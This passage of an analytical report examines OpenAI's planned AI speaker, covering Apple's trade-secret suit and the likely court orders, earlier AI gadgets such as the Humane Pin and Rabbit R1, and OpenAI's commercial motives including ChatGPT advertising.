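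Apple filed the motion on 3 August. It sought an order barring OpenAI and the two former employees from accessing, acquiring, using or disclosing the disputed information, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Two days later OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that its innocent explanation of Tan's conduct was "at least equally plausible" when compared with Apple's. Apple replied that a case goes forward when two plausible explanations compete, MacRumors (2026) reported. Apple also argued that describing its secrets in detail in a public filing would give them away. That is true, but OpenAI can hardly avoid using a method without being told which one is off limits. Courts usually deal with this by letting the parties file the details under seal.

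OpenAI opposed the injunction on 31 August, calling the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making" and a "witch hunt", according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026). It said Apple had failed to show that its former employees had stolen any confidential information, according to MacRumors' *Apple Lawsuits*. OpenAI also blamed Apple's "sloppy procedures". This is partly a legal argument, because Apple must have taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets. Those steps do not have to be perfect, so Apple would probably not lose its protection over one login flaw.

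On the same day, Apple accused OpenAI of destroying evidence. On 13 October, Judge Davila ordered OpenAI to produce certain documents on a faster timetable and called Apple's concerns about preserving some evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026) reported that the order also gave Apple testimony from OpenAI employees, though not everything it had requested.

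At the hearing on the motion the next day, the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information. He was less receptive to the inspections. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He’s ‘Likely’ to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, quotes him as saying a search of every device and repository holding Apple's secrets sounded like a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, replied that OpenAI had "a few bad apples", not 400, and that Apple would inspect only a small number of people.

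"Highly likely" strongly suggests a ban on OpenAI's use of Apple's information. It is much weaker evidence about the device, because the judge could impose that ban without deciding whether any of the information had reached the product.

OpenAI then made an offer of its own, agreeing not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic images, which are exact copies of a device's storage, from 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. The promise not to use the secrets added little to what Apple says OpenAI had accepted in the summer. Collecting the images was a real concession because it preserves evidence that someone could otherwise delete.

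OpenAI's offer not to use Apple's trade secrets does not imply that it has them, although the headline of AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) suggested that OpenAI was "seemingly" admitting this. A defendant can promise not to use something it denies having, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to do so after the judge's remark.

Later in October, Judge Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). He seems more willing to let Apple gather evidence than to let it search OpenAI's systems freely.

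### The countersuit and the missing order

Hours before the October hearing, OpenAI countered by telling the court that a former employee, who had come from Apple and later returned there, had sent more than a hundred confidential files about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts. The files included hardware images, engineering data and supplier information. OpenAI also said the employee had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. It asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Apple said it had found no evidence to support the allegation.

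OpenAI filed the counterclaims on 27 November. *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Shultz, 2026) quotes the filing, in which OpenAI calls the worker "Employee X" and says they took "dozens" of documents containing trade secrets. The October figure may have included files that were confidential but not secret enough to sue over. OpenAI now suspects that Employee X, who stayed for six months, joined to take the documents, but its only public evidence is the timing.

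OpenAI also makes a broader complaint in its countersuit, that Apple encourages staff to keep work files in personal iCloud accounts and then accuses them of theft when they leave with those accounts. Shultz found the general point believable but was not persuaded by OpenAI's defence of Tan and Liu. That seems about right, because Apple's habits could explain why somebody still had old files but not why somebody was asked to bring parts to an interview.

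No outlet appears to have reported a written ruling on the injunction in November or early December. Some order probably exists, because an Apple spokesperson told CBS News that OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information". Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) includes that quotation but, relying on 9to5Mac, still describes the injunction as a request. The judge may have turned OpenAI's undertaking into an order and left the rest of the motion for later, which would fit both statements. He may also have granted the injunction with little publicity, but that is less likely because so many outlets follow the case.

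There is also no clear report of a decision on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case. Defendants normally file counterclaims with their formal answer, which they can delay while such a request is pending, so the countersuit suggests that at least part of Apple's case survived.

### A ban on using secrets and a ban on selling the device

The table lists the orders Judge Davila could plausibly make before a trial, with estimates of how each would affect a spring 2027 launch.

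| Order | What OpenAI would have to do | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| No use of specified secrets, with none in the device | Keep its existing promise | Almost none |
| No use of specified secrets, with one in the device | Replace the method or part | Weeks to months |
| Inspection of some employees' devices | Hand over the devices and answer questions | Small |
| Limits on what named engineers may work on | Reassign their work | Small for most people, serious for Tan |
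| No sales of the device | Keep it off the market | A delay for as long as the order lasts |

If OpenAI is telling the truth, it is in the position described in the first row, and the injunction would be embarrassing but not an obstacle. The main risk is the situation in the second row. Selling a ring finished by a barred method could count as using that method, so even an order that doesn't mention sales could keep that version of the device out of shops. OpenAI could still sell a version with a different finish.

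The length of the delay would depend heavily on when the order came. Suppose, using invented dates and durations, that OpenAI plans to ship on 31 March 2027 and has to start making cases ten weeks earlier, on 20 January. If the judge bars the finishing method on 15 December and a replacement takes 12 weeks to develop and test, OpenAI could start making cases on 9 March and ship on 18 May, seven weeks late. If the same order came on 1 March, the device would ship on 2 August, four months late, and OpenAI might have to scrap cases it had already made. OpenAI would therefore be wise to test an alternative before any ruling. It has known about the claim since July, so it may already have done so.

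OpenAI can replace a finish, but other secrets would be harder to remove. If Liu's files had influenced how it tests circuit boards, engineers would have to work out which choices depended on the files and repeat some of the tests, though buyers would probably notice no difference.

A sales ban before trial looks very unlikely. Apple would have to ask for one and show that the device depends on its secrets so heavily that a narrower order wouldn't be enough. A sales ban would also harm OpenAI far more than a ban on using the secrets, and the judge would weigh that against Apple. But if the evidence Apple is now collecting shows that a central part of the device came from its files, Apple could return to court in early 2027 with a much stronger request.

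Apple could also slow the device without a court order. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI accuses Apple of discouraging hardware suppliers from working on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI also accuses Apple of "coercing and threatening" companies that do business with both. So far these are only OpenAI's allegations. But even without a threat, a supplier might turn OpenAI down because it saw Apple sue over another supplier's work. Tan also has to defend himself in a lawsuit while preparing a product for manufacturing.

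There is little sign of a delay so far. Five months before Apple sued, OpenAI said the device would ship no earlier than the end of February 2027, and in December Gurman still expected a launch in 2027. His forecast is weak evidence against a delay, because the device could slip by several months and still launch that year.

### Waymo v. Uber, and a trial after the launch

The best-known comparison is Waymo's 2017 lawsuit against Uber. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, said that an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving and that Uber had benefited from them. Three months after Waymo sued, the judge ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski away from work on lidar, a laser sensor, but did not shut down Uber's self-driving programme. The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, and Waymo received Uber shares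 worth about $245 million.

That order falls in the middle rows of the table, and a similar one is a reasonable guess for OpenAI. But Uber was years from selling a self-driving car, while OpenAI may be months from selling a speaker, so OpenAI could lose a production run where Uber lost some research time. JURIST noted that Apple's suit against Rivos, a chip start-up that had hired Apple engineers, also ended in a settlement.

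The court has scheduled the trial for 19 July 2027, according to Inquisitr. If OpenAI ships in the spring, the device will have been on sale for several months before a jury hears the case. If Apple wins, it could get damages, a royalty on each unit, or a permanent order forcing OpenAI to change a product people already own. OpenAI is preparing to go public and would presumably like to settle first. Apple has less reason to hurry, because the uncertainty hurts OpenAI more.

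## What do the Humane AI Pin, the Rabbit R1 and smart speakers suggest about its chances?

If OpenAI overcomes Apple's legal challenge and releases its speaker, it will be selling a kind of product with a poor record. Humane sold roughly 10,000 AI Pins and switched them all off within a year. Rabbit shipped about ten times as many R1s but no longer makes them. Both devices were portable, though. If OpenAI's first device mostly stays at home, Amazon's Echo is a closer precedent, and its sales are more encouraging than its profits.

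### The Humane AI Pin

Humane's founders, Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, had worked at Apple. They showed the Pin in November 2023 and shipped it in April 2024. Humane first promoted it as a smartphone replacement, then retreated from that claim. Humane's pitch was much like the one Altman later made for OpenAI's device. The Pin would supply information unobtrusively, and Bongiorno promised that it would become more useful the more its owner told it.

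The Pin was a small square computer that attached to the wearer's clothes with a magnet. To ask a question, the wearer held a finger on its touchpad and spoke. The Pin sent the request to Humane's servers, which used AI models from OpenAI, Google and open-source developers. It then spoke the answer or projected it onto the wearer's palm with a laser. Wong, in *Humane’s Ai Pin Isn't Ready to Replace Your Phone*, waited up to six seconds for the weather. The Verge's reviewer waited close to ten, according to Gizmodo's *Early Reviewers of Humane AI Pin Aren’t Impressed*.

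The Pin's answers were often wrong. It told Wired's reviewer that California had banned high-fructose corn syrup. When Wong asked it to describe a living room at 1:29 a.m. with the blinds drawn, it mentioned trees outside the window and, after further questions, described buildings and a blue sky. It also lacked basic functions. The Verge's review, which Siegler quotes, said it could not set a timer or read a calendar. It could recommend a restaurant but not give directions there, and Tidal was the only music service it supported.

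Reviewers liked the Pin's live translation, and most thought the device was well made, apart from its battery and the heat it gave off. YouTube technology reviewer Marques Brownlee once drained a spare battery in two hours with hardly any use. The Washington Post's reviewer found that the Pin sometimes shut itself off until it cooled. Cult of Mac reported that Engadget's reviewer felt burned whenever the metal edges touched her skin.

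The cheapest Humane AI Pin cost $699 and required a $24 monthly plan for a phone number, mobile data, the AI models and online storage. Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 Pins in the first year. Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins faster than the company can sell them* reports that internal documents The Verge obtained in August 2024 showed about 10,000 sold and 3,000 returned. Since May, customers had returned more Pins than they had bought. Humane could not refurbish the returned Pins, according to MacRumors' *Returns of Humane AI Pin Outpacing Sales* (2024).

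Humane disputed the data, and the figures aren't quite consistent. MacRumors put returns at $1 million, but 3,000 Pins at $699 would be worth about $2.1 million. The number sold has some official support. In October 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Humane Recalls Charge Case Accessory for Ai Pin* announced a recall of about 10,500 of the Pin's charging cases because their batteries could overheat and start a fire. Humane supplied the case with the Pin, so the number of Pins sold should be similar.

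Lazzaro (2025) reported in *The downfall of AI startup Humane reveals the perils of the AI race* that Humane cut the Pin's price to $499 but kept the monthly fee. In February 2025, Humane sold most of its assets to HP for $116 million, about half of the roughly $230 million that investors had put in. HP (2025) said it was getting Humane's software platform, its engineers and more than 300 patents and patent applications, but it did not want the Pin. HP formed a lab called HP IQ from Humane's team and has since given the same name to an AI product that it planned to introduce on some of its computers in 2026.

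The Pins stopped connecting to Humane's servers on 28 February 2025. Gruber (2025) noted that owners had ten days' notice, that only those within 90 days of the original shipment date could get a refund, and that people who bought at launch had spent at least $1,000 (the base model and 11 months of fees come to $963 before tax). Consumer Reports' *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* (2025) objected to companies selling connected devices without a plan to keep them working. By June 2025 nobody was left to provide the remedy for the recalled charging case, and the safety commission told owners to throw it away.

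### The Rabbit R1

Rabbit unveiled the R1 in January 2024 at the CES electronics fair in Las Vegas. It was a bright orange square with a small touchscreen, a scroll wheel and a swivelling camera, and it cost $199 with no subscription. The R1 was supposed to carry out tasks, while the Pin mostly answered questions. Rabbit trained software to operate services such as Uber and DoorDash through their normal interfaces, using the owner's login, so someone could hold down a button and ask for a taxi or a burger.

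The R1 mostly failed at this when reviewers tried it. In Tom's Guide's *Rabbit R1 review*, it once quoted more than $200 for a ride of just over a mile, and it never completed a booking. A request for a barbecue burger from a named local restaurant took nearly a minute and brought up Five Guys instead. In ZDNET's *I tested the AI gadget that got the internet buzzing*, the R1 could not get past the DoorDash checkout either. It took 11 seconds to answer a simple question about the stock market. The R1 did correctly answer a follow-up question about a baseball game that the reviewer's iPhone could not handle, but it had no email, text messages, alarms or timers.

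Estimates of the Rabbit R1's battery life varied. ZDNET got about three hours, Gizmodo's *An Attempt at Reviewing the Rabbit R1* (2024) reported five to six, and the device Tom's Guide tested was usually below half charge by 2 p.m. Rabbit released an update in the first week that it said improved idle battery life, so reviewers may not all have tested the same software.

Jesse Lyu, Rabbit's founder and chief executive, says the R1 was a business success. In September 2026, TechSpot's *Rabbit launches OS3, an agentic AI platform for desktop, Telegram, and iMessage* (2026) reported Lyu's figures of more than 100,000 units shipped, a return rate below 5% and a gross margin of 45% to 50%. At $199 each, 100,000 units would have brought in about $20 million and left $9 million to $10 million after hardware costs. Rabbit has also raised about $60 million from investors, but it still ran short of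 money. Tom's Guide's *What’s next for Rabbit?* (2025) found that some staff had gone unpaid since July 2025 and that three of the 26 employees were on strike. Lyu blamed a cancelled launch in India and has since raised more money.

The low return rate is also weaker evidence of satisfaction than it looks, because a disappointed buyer may put a $199 device in a drawer instead of returning it. Lyu said that about 5,000 people used the R1 daily, according to Stinson's *An interview with Rabbit founder Jesse Lyu on the Rabbit R1*. That is 5% of the units Rabbit says it has shipped to date, though the share at the time of the interview would have been higher if many of those units were sold later.

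Rabbit now has 15 employees and is selling its remaining R1s, with no plans for an R2. It has kept improving the software, and its latest product, OS3, controls computers that people already own. Users either connect and pay for their own accounts with companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or run a free model. Rabbit's next device is a small computer for people who program by describing what they want to an AI.

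### What Altman and Ive have said about them

Altman was a significant shareholder in Humane, the Pin's maker, while he was secretly discussing a rival device with Ive, according to Black's *Has Humane Created the Next iPhone—or the Next Google Glass?* In October 2023 he told the journalist Joanna Stern that there was "something great to do" in AI hardware but that he did not yet know what it was. When The New York Times asked him about the Pin a month later, he said that customers would decide and that it was perhaps "a bridge too far" (quoted in Techyes, *It sure seems like Humane investor Sam Altman doesn’t care much for*, 2023). Investors usually talk up their companies before a launch, so his doubts were probably sincere, though by then he also had a competing project.

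Ive was harsher. In a Bloomberg interview about the io deal in May 2025, he called the Pin and the R1 "very poor products" and complained of a lack of new thinking in the industry, according to Mezha's *Jony Ive called Rabbit and Humane bad products*. Few reviewers would disagree about the products. But the Pin is an awkward example for Ive, because it came from former Apple designers who cared about the same things he does. Wong compared its workmanship to an iPhone's and admired even the hinge on the charging case, but users still waited ten seconds for the weather. The quality of OpenAI's device will depend at least as much on its software as on its hardware.

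### Would the speaker fail for the same reasons?

The table lists the main complaints about the two gadgets and compares them with the reported speaker.

| Complaint | Pin and R1 | OpenAI's speaker, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answers | 6 to 11 seconds for simple questions | Probably avoids it |
| Wrong answers | Frequent on both | Shares it, but less severely |
| Heat and battery life | Serious on the Pin; short battery life on both | Mostly avoids it |
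| A phone did the job better | Both | Shares it |
| Monthly fee | Pin only | Cannot yet be judged |
| Few links to other services | Both | Probably avoids it, except for approvals |
| Useless without the maker's servers | The Pin, as its owners found out | Shares it, but a shutdown is less likely |

OpenAI's strongest case for doing better is on speed. GPT-Live answers quickly and can keep talking while another model looks something up, so a ten-second wait for the weather would be surprising. Errors are harder to rule out. Today's models make far fewer than those of early 2024, but a speaker without a screen can't easily show its sources, and people tend to check answers less when they have to fetch a phone to do it.

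Heat matters much less in a speaker that sits on a counter than in a device worn against the chest, and the owner can leave the speaker plugged in. The Dots agents already connect to thousands of apps. But GPT-Live doesn't accept spoken approval, so the problem of how someone approves a purchase or an email without a screen is still unsolved.

OpenAI has not announced a price for the device or any accompanying service. Rabbit's experience suggests that an ongoing fee is hard to avoid. Rabbit charged customers once for a product that cost it money with every use, and it now asks them to bring their own paid AI. OpenAI could include the speaker in subscriptions that many ChatGPT users already have, which would feel quite different from Humane's extra $24.

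The most serious problem is that people already have phones. In the 2025 Tom's Guide article, friends who were shown various AI gadgets always asked why they existed when a phone was already at hand. Lyu agreed that nobody wants to carry two devices. Tony Fadell, who led the development of the iPod, made a broader criticism in October 2026. He showed an audience at MIT the Pin, the R1 and a pendant from a company called Limitless, and said they had failed because they did not truly meet any need, according to IT之家's *“iPod之父”法德尔分析Rabbit R1等初代AI设备为何失败* (2026).

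The objection also applies to OpenAI's speaker. Its advantage over a phone is largest when the owner's hands are full or the phone is in another room, and smart speakers that cost about $100 already work well in those situations. The objection is easy to make about the Pin in hindsight, but the Pin's translation met a real need, and people might have forgiven its other gaps if it had been quick and reliable.

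### The Echo sold widely and lost money

Amazon introduced the Echo in November 2014 and created the market for smart speakers. In February 2025 it said that customers had bought more than 600 million devices with its assistant, Alexa, a total that includes devices other than speakers. Unlike the Pin and the R1, smart speakers show that millions of people want a device at home that they can talk to, even if they own a phone.

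However, most Echo owners used it for little more than playing music, setting timers and controlling lights, according to internal Amazon documents that Bloomberg described in 2021. In some years, 15% to 25% of new Alexa users had stopped using it by their second week.

This was expensive for Amazon, which sold the devices at or near cost and expected to profit later from what people did with them, including shopping, but earned nothing when they set a timer. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. That business also made Kindle readers, Fire TV sticks and other products, so the figure overstates what the Echo lost. Business Insider reported in 2022 that the division that included Alexa lost about $3 billion in one quarter.

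OpenAI would be starting from a different position, because at $300 to $400 it could probably make a profit on each speaker. But running costs could then use up that profit. An Echo that only sets timers costs Amazon little to run, while a speaker that holds long conversations uses a large model the whole time. If OpenAI earned $100 on each sale and the average owner talked for ten minutes a day, usage would cost $15 a month at GPT-Live-1.1's list price of $0.05 a minute, and the profit would be gone in under seven months. If OpenAI's own costs were half the list price, the profit would last about 13 months.

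Amazon lost money because owners did too little with the Echo. OpenAI could lose money if owners use its speaker heavily without paying for a subscription. It would still be in a better position than Amazon was, since people who talk to a device every day are more likely to pay for it.

### Can better AI change how people use a speaker?

Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on large language models, in February 2025. It is free for members of Prime, Amazon's delivery and video service, and costs $19.99 a month for everyone else. Amazon took about a year to open it to everyone in the United States. In January 2026, Amazon said that people with Alexa+ were having two to three times as many conversations as they had with the old Alexa.

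That is some evidence against the view that people have permanently settled on music and timers. But the figure comes from Amazon and covers an early-access period, when keen users were probably overrepresented. Three times a small number of requests may still be a small number. The figure is also almost no guide to willingness to pay, because Prime costs less than Alexa+ on its own, so few people have any reason to buy Alexa+ separately.

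Google began replacing the assistant on its existing speakers with Gemini for Home in October 2025, also through early access. Basic use is free, but the feature most like OpenAI's, a mode for free-flowing conversation called Gemini Live, requires a subscription that starts at $10 a month. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that critics especially praised Gemini Live on Google's new speaker.

Critics evidently value good conversation in a speaker, and Google's still makes enough mistakes to leave OpenAI room for a better one. But both rivals can improve the speakers people already own with software updates. OpenAI has to persuade the same people to buy another speaker, so its assistant would need to be noticeably better than the one they get for free.

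### AI glasses did sell

The clearest success among recent AI devices is the smart glasses that Meta makes with EssilorLuxottica, the owner of Ray-Ban. EssilorLuxottica said in February 2026 that it had sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, after about two million in the previous two years combined. That figure comes from the maker itself, and most AI gadgets have no comparable figure. It also fits an estimate of around 10 million AI glasses a year from all companies, which Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm gave Axios in January 2026. Amon's forecast of 100 million a year by 2026 or 2027 deserves much less weight, since Qualcomm sells the chips.

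Like the Pin, the glasses had a small battery, depended on a data centre for most of their AI, and put a camera on the wearer's body. They sold anyway, so none of these faults is fatal on its own. An important difference is that the glasses are still useful when the AI is poor. They work as ordinary sunglasses or prescription glasses, play music, and take photographs from eye level, whereas Wong couldn't find anywhere on his clothes where the Pin would take a well-framed picture. They also connect to the owner's phone instead of competing with it.

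Sales of Meta's glasses were growing quickly in 2025. The Tom's Guide article from that year took a gloomier view, citing a $4.4 billion quarterly loss at Reality Labs, the Meta division responsible for the glasses, as a sign that people were not buying. The loss is poor evidence of weak demand, because Reality Labs also pays for virtual reality headsets and long-term research. It does show that Meta, like Amazon and unlike Humane, could afford to lose money on devices for years.

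OpenAI's speaker falls somewhere between the glasses and the Pin. It would play music and control lights even if its owner never had a real conversation with it, but a $100 speaker does those things too.

### How much can so few cases predict?

The Pin and the R1 are almost a single case, because two small start-ups released them within weeks of each other in the spring of 2024, when models were slower and much less reliable, and reviewers had the same complaints about both. They are good evidence that people won't tolerate a slow, unreliable assistant just because it is new, but tell us little about the chances of a product that uses models almost three years newer, comes from a far larger company and is rarely taken out of the house.

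Their sales are an especially bad guide. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in January 2026. If one in a thousand of them bought a speaker, OpenAI would sell 800,000, 80 times as many as Humane managed. It could do that even with a mediocre product. OpenAI is therefore very unlikely to shut off the servers within a year, as Humane did with the Pin. It is much easier to imagine a failure like the Echo's, in which many people buy the speaker but use it mostly to set timers.

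OpenAI's plan depends most on the speaker offering advice unasked, which none of these products tests. The Pin and the R1 were activated by a button, and the Echo is activated by its name. ElliQ does start conversations, but it serves older adults, many of whom live alone and may welcome an unprompted joke more than a busy family would. We don't yet know whether most households want a speaker that offers advice unasked, and sales in the first weeks won't tell us. Codex Micro, after all, sold out in 12 hours. The share of owners still talking to the speaker a month later would be much better evidence.

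## Why does OpenAI want to sell hardware?

A device of its own would give OpenAI a direct route to its users and might get them to use more of what its models can already do. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, named this second aim in January 2026, though she was not writing about hardware. Both are better reasons to want a device than the income, which would make little difference to OpenAI's finances unless it sold an enormous number of speakers.

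### "Practical adoption"

Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, made "practical adoption" OpenAI's focus for the year. OpenAI published the post on its site on 18 January, the day before Lehane spoke in Davos. By practical adoption, Friar meant closing the gap between what AI makes possible and how people, companies and countries use it day to day. For example, someone might pay for ChatGPT but only ask it to tidy up emails, because they have never thought to ask the same model to compare their insurance policies, which it could also do.

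Friar saw the largest opportunities in health, science and business. Constellation Research's *OpenAI’s 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise* read this as a turn towards business customers, and Friar's next remarks fit that reading. Nine days later, Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*, reported that Friar saw a "mismatch" between AI's abilities and the value companies were getting from it. A kitchen speaker would do very little to help companies get more of that value.

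The post does not mention a device, even where Friar lists future sources of revenue such as licensing and charging by results. The omission is weak evidence about OpenAI's plans, because the company was keeping the device secret. Friar did expect the next phase to bring agents that "run continuously, carry context over time, and take action across tools", which is close to how Bloomberg's sources later described the speaker. A proactive assistant could also narrow the gap for consumers, because its owner would not have to know what to ask for.

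Friar gave these figures for OpenAI's growth:

| Year | Annualised revenue | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 gigawatts |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 gigawatts |
| 2025 | Over $20 billion | About 1.9 gigawatts |

She argued that revenue tracks computing power and that more computing power would have brought in customers faster. The two did grow at almost the same rate, but OpenAI also buys computing power when it expects more customers, so the figures don't show which one drives the other.

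Revenue has grown a lot since then. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported a rise of nearly 50%, citing a person familiar with the matter. Growth then stalled. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target. Annualised revenue projects revenue from a recent period over twelve months, and OpenAI won't explain how it calculates the figure, so a comparison with Friar's figures is only rough. The Journal's sources partly blamed a poor reception for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, a problem that more computing power would not have fixed.

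OpenAI also spends far more than it earns. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) relayed the Journal's judgement that the company was still far from profitable. Forlini reported that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and had $130 billion on its balance sheet. According to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the same Journal report, OpenAI's computing commitments came to about $750 billion by the end of the decade. Any new consumer business has to be very large to matter next to these sums.

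### Advertising in ChatGPT

One such business is advertising. On 16 January, two days before Friar's post, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the rules. Ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI would label them and keep them separate from the answers. It would never sell users' data to advertisers or let advertisers see users' conversations. Users could turn off personalisation, and OpenAI would not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT.

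OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February with logged-in adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, the $8 subscription. Plus and the more expensive plans have no ads. OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts that it knows or predicts belong to people under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI has since extended the ads to people who use ChatGPT without logging in.

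OpenAI chooses an ad by comparing what advertisers have submitted with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to before. A person looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. The advertiser learns only how many people saw or clicked on the ad.

Friar defended the plan in Davos on 21 January. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) quotes her as saying that OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". Ads help to pay for free access, but also for the rest of OpenAI's spending, and a company losing this much money would have had good reason to sell them anyway.

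ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. By 11 August the ads had reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion, from tens of thousands of advertisers. Friar said in early December that it had since reached $2 billion, then jumped to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $2 billion figure, about 4% of OpenAI's total revenue, is probably the better guide to an ordinary month.

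Advertisers seem less certain of the value. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*, reported in June that the price of a thousand views had dropped from $60 to $25 within weeks. That could mean that demand was weak or that OpenAI had more space to sell. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that several agencies had complained of poor results days before OpenAI announced its milestone. OpenAI said in March that the ads had not affected consumer trust, but it was relying on its own measures and had been running the ads for less than seven weeks.

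### Could the speaker carry ads?

ChatGPT's current ad format would not work on a device without a screen. OpenAI places each ad below the response, with a headline, picture, logo and link. A speaker would have to read the ad aloud, and listeners could not glance past it.

The rules would make spoken ads awkward too. OpenAI can remove ads that imitate ChatGPT's "appearance, functionality, or voice" in a way that could mislead people, so a spoken ad would need a different voice, or at least a clear signal before and after it. OpenAI would also have to decide which person's ad rules apply when people share a speaker. It can withhold ads from a teenager's account, but a teenager in the kitchen would be talking to a speaker registered to a parent.

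Neither the January announcement nor the February post about testing mentions voice chats or hardware. OpenAI has promised an ad-free option for ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether that would cover the speaker. The February post also left open the possibility of new ad formats. Still, spoken ads seem unlikely at launch. Altman has promised a calm device, and buyers who had paid $300 for one would not want to hear commercials. Many early buyers will probably also have a Plus or Pro subscription, which excludes ads.

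Another possible reason is that OpenAI could use conversations with the speaker to choose the ads people see on their phones. If it treated those conversations as ordinary chats, its existing rules on personalisation would seem to allow this for users on the free and Go plans. Digiday's *OpenAI’s bold vision for ChatGPT seems poised for a familiar business model* made a similar argument in 2025, before ChatGPT had any ads, suggesting that advertising could pay for the hardware and that an always-on device would produce the kind of information advertisers want. OpenAI has an incentive to do this but has not announced any such plan.

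### A way around Apple and Google

ChatGPT reaches people's phones through software that Apple and Google control. They decide which assistant opens when someone holds down a button and how much an app can listen or do in the background. Apple's standard commission on subscriptions bought in an iPhone app has been 30% in the first year and 15% after that, so Apple could take $6 of a $20 Plus subscription. Users can avoid this by subscribing on OpenAI's website. Both companies also have their own assistants, and in January 2026 they announced that Google's Gemini models would support a new version of Apple's Siri.

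This is a good reason to want a device, although ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users largely on other companies' phones and computers. Apple or Google could later put ChatGPT at a disadvantage, for example by giving their own assistants abilities that they deny to it.

A speaker would only partly protect OpenAI from this, because its owner would still need a phone outside the home and probably for setup and approvals. The phone that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo has described would give OpenAI much more independence but would be far harder to build and sell. The speaker may make most sense as practice for the phone.

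### More context for the assistant

A device could also give the assistant more information about its owner, because a camera and microphones pick up things that a phone app misses. But much of the most useful context doesn't require new hardware. OpenAI's Dots agents can already read email and calendars with permission, and those probably contain most of the relevant appointments and purchases. Kuo argues that a phone captures the most about a person, which is also an argument against a speaker, since it would collect nothing about its owner during the hours they spent elsewhere.

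The extra context is worth having only if it makes suggestions noticeably better. OpenAI could partly test this before it sells any speakers by checking how often people accept unprompted advice from Dots.

### One per cent of ChatGPT's users

OpenAI said at DevDay in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If 1% of them bought a speaker at $300, OpenAI would sell 12 million speakers and take in $3.6 billion before costs. That is about 7% of its current annualised revenue, or less if the sales took more than a year.

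If one per cent of ChatGPT users bought the device, OpenAI would sell 12 million, which would be a great success for a new gadget and well above the 2025 sales of Meta's smart glasses. But many users pay nothing for ChatGPT, and some live in countries where OpenAI may not sell the device.

The table uses a price of $300, where the ranges reported in February and August meet. It also uses an invented cost of $240 to make, deliver and sell each speaker, because OpenAI's real cost is not public. That leaves a profit of $60 per speaker.

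| Speakers sold | Share of weekly users | Sales | Sales as a share of $50 billion | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 1 in 1,000 | $360 million | Under 1% | $72 million |
| 12 million | 1 in 100 | $3.6 billion | 7% | $720 million |
| 100 million | 1 in 12 | $30 billion | 60% | $6 billion |

The profit from 12 million sales would cover less than six days of OpenAI's 2026 cash burn. Advertising looks like a much easier way to make money. At the pace Friar gave for the weeks before Cyber Monday, it brings in $2 billion a year without factories or product returns.

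### Altman's 100 million devices

The last row of the table is Altman's reported goal. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that he had told staff OpenAI would ship 100 million devices faster than any company had ever shipped 100 million of something new. Apple's iPad took about two and a half years to sell that many. To match that pace, OpenAI would have to sell about 40 million devices a year, more than three times the number in the 1% example.

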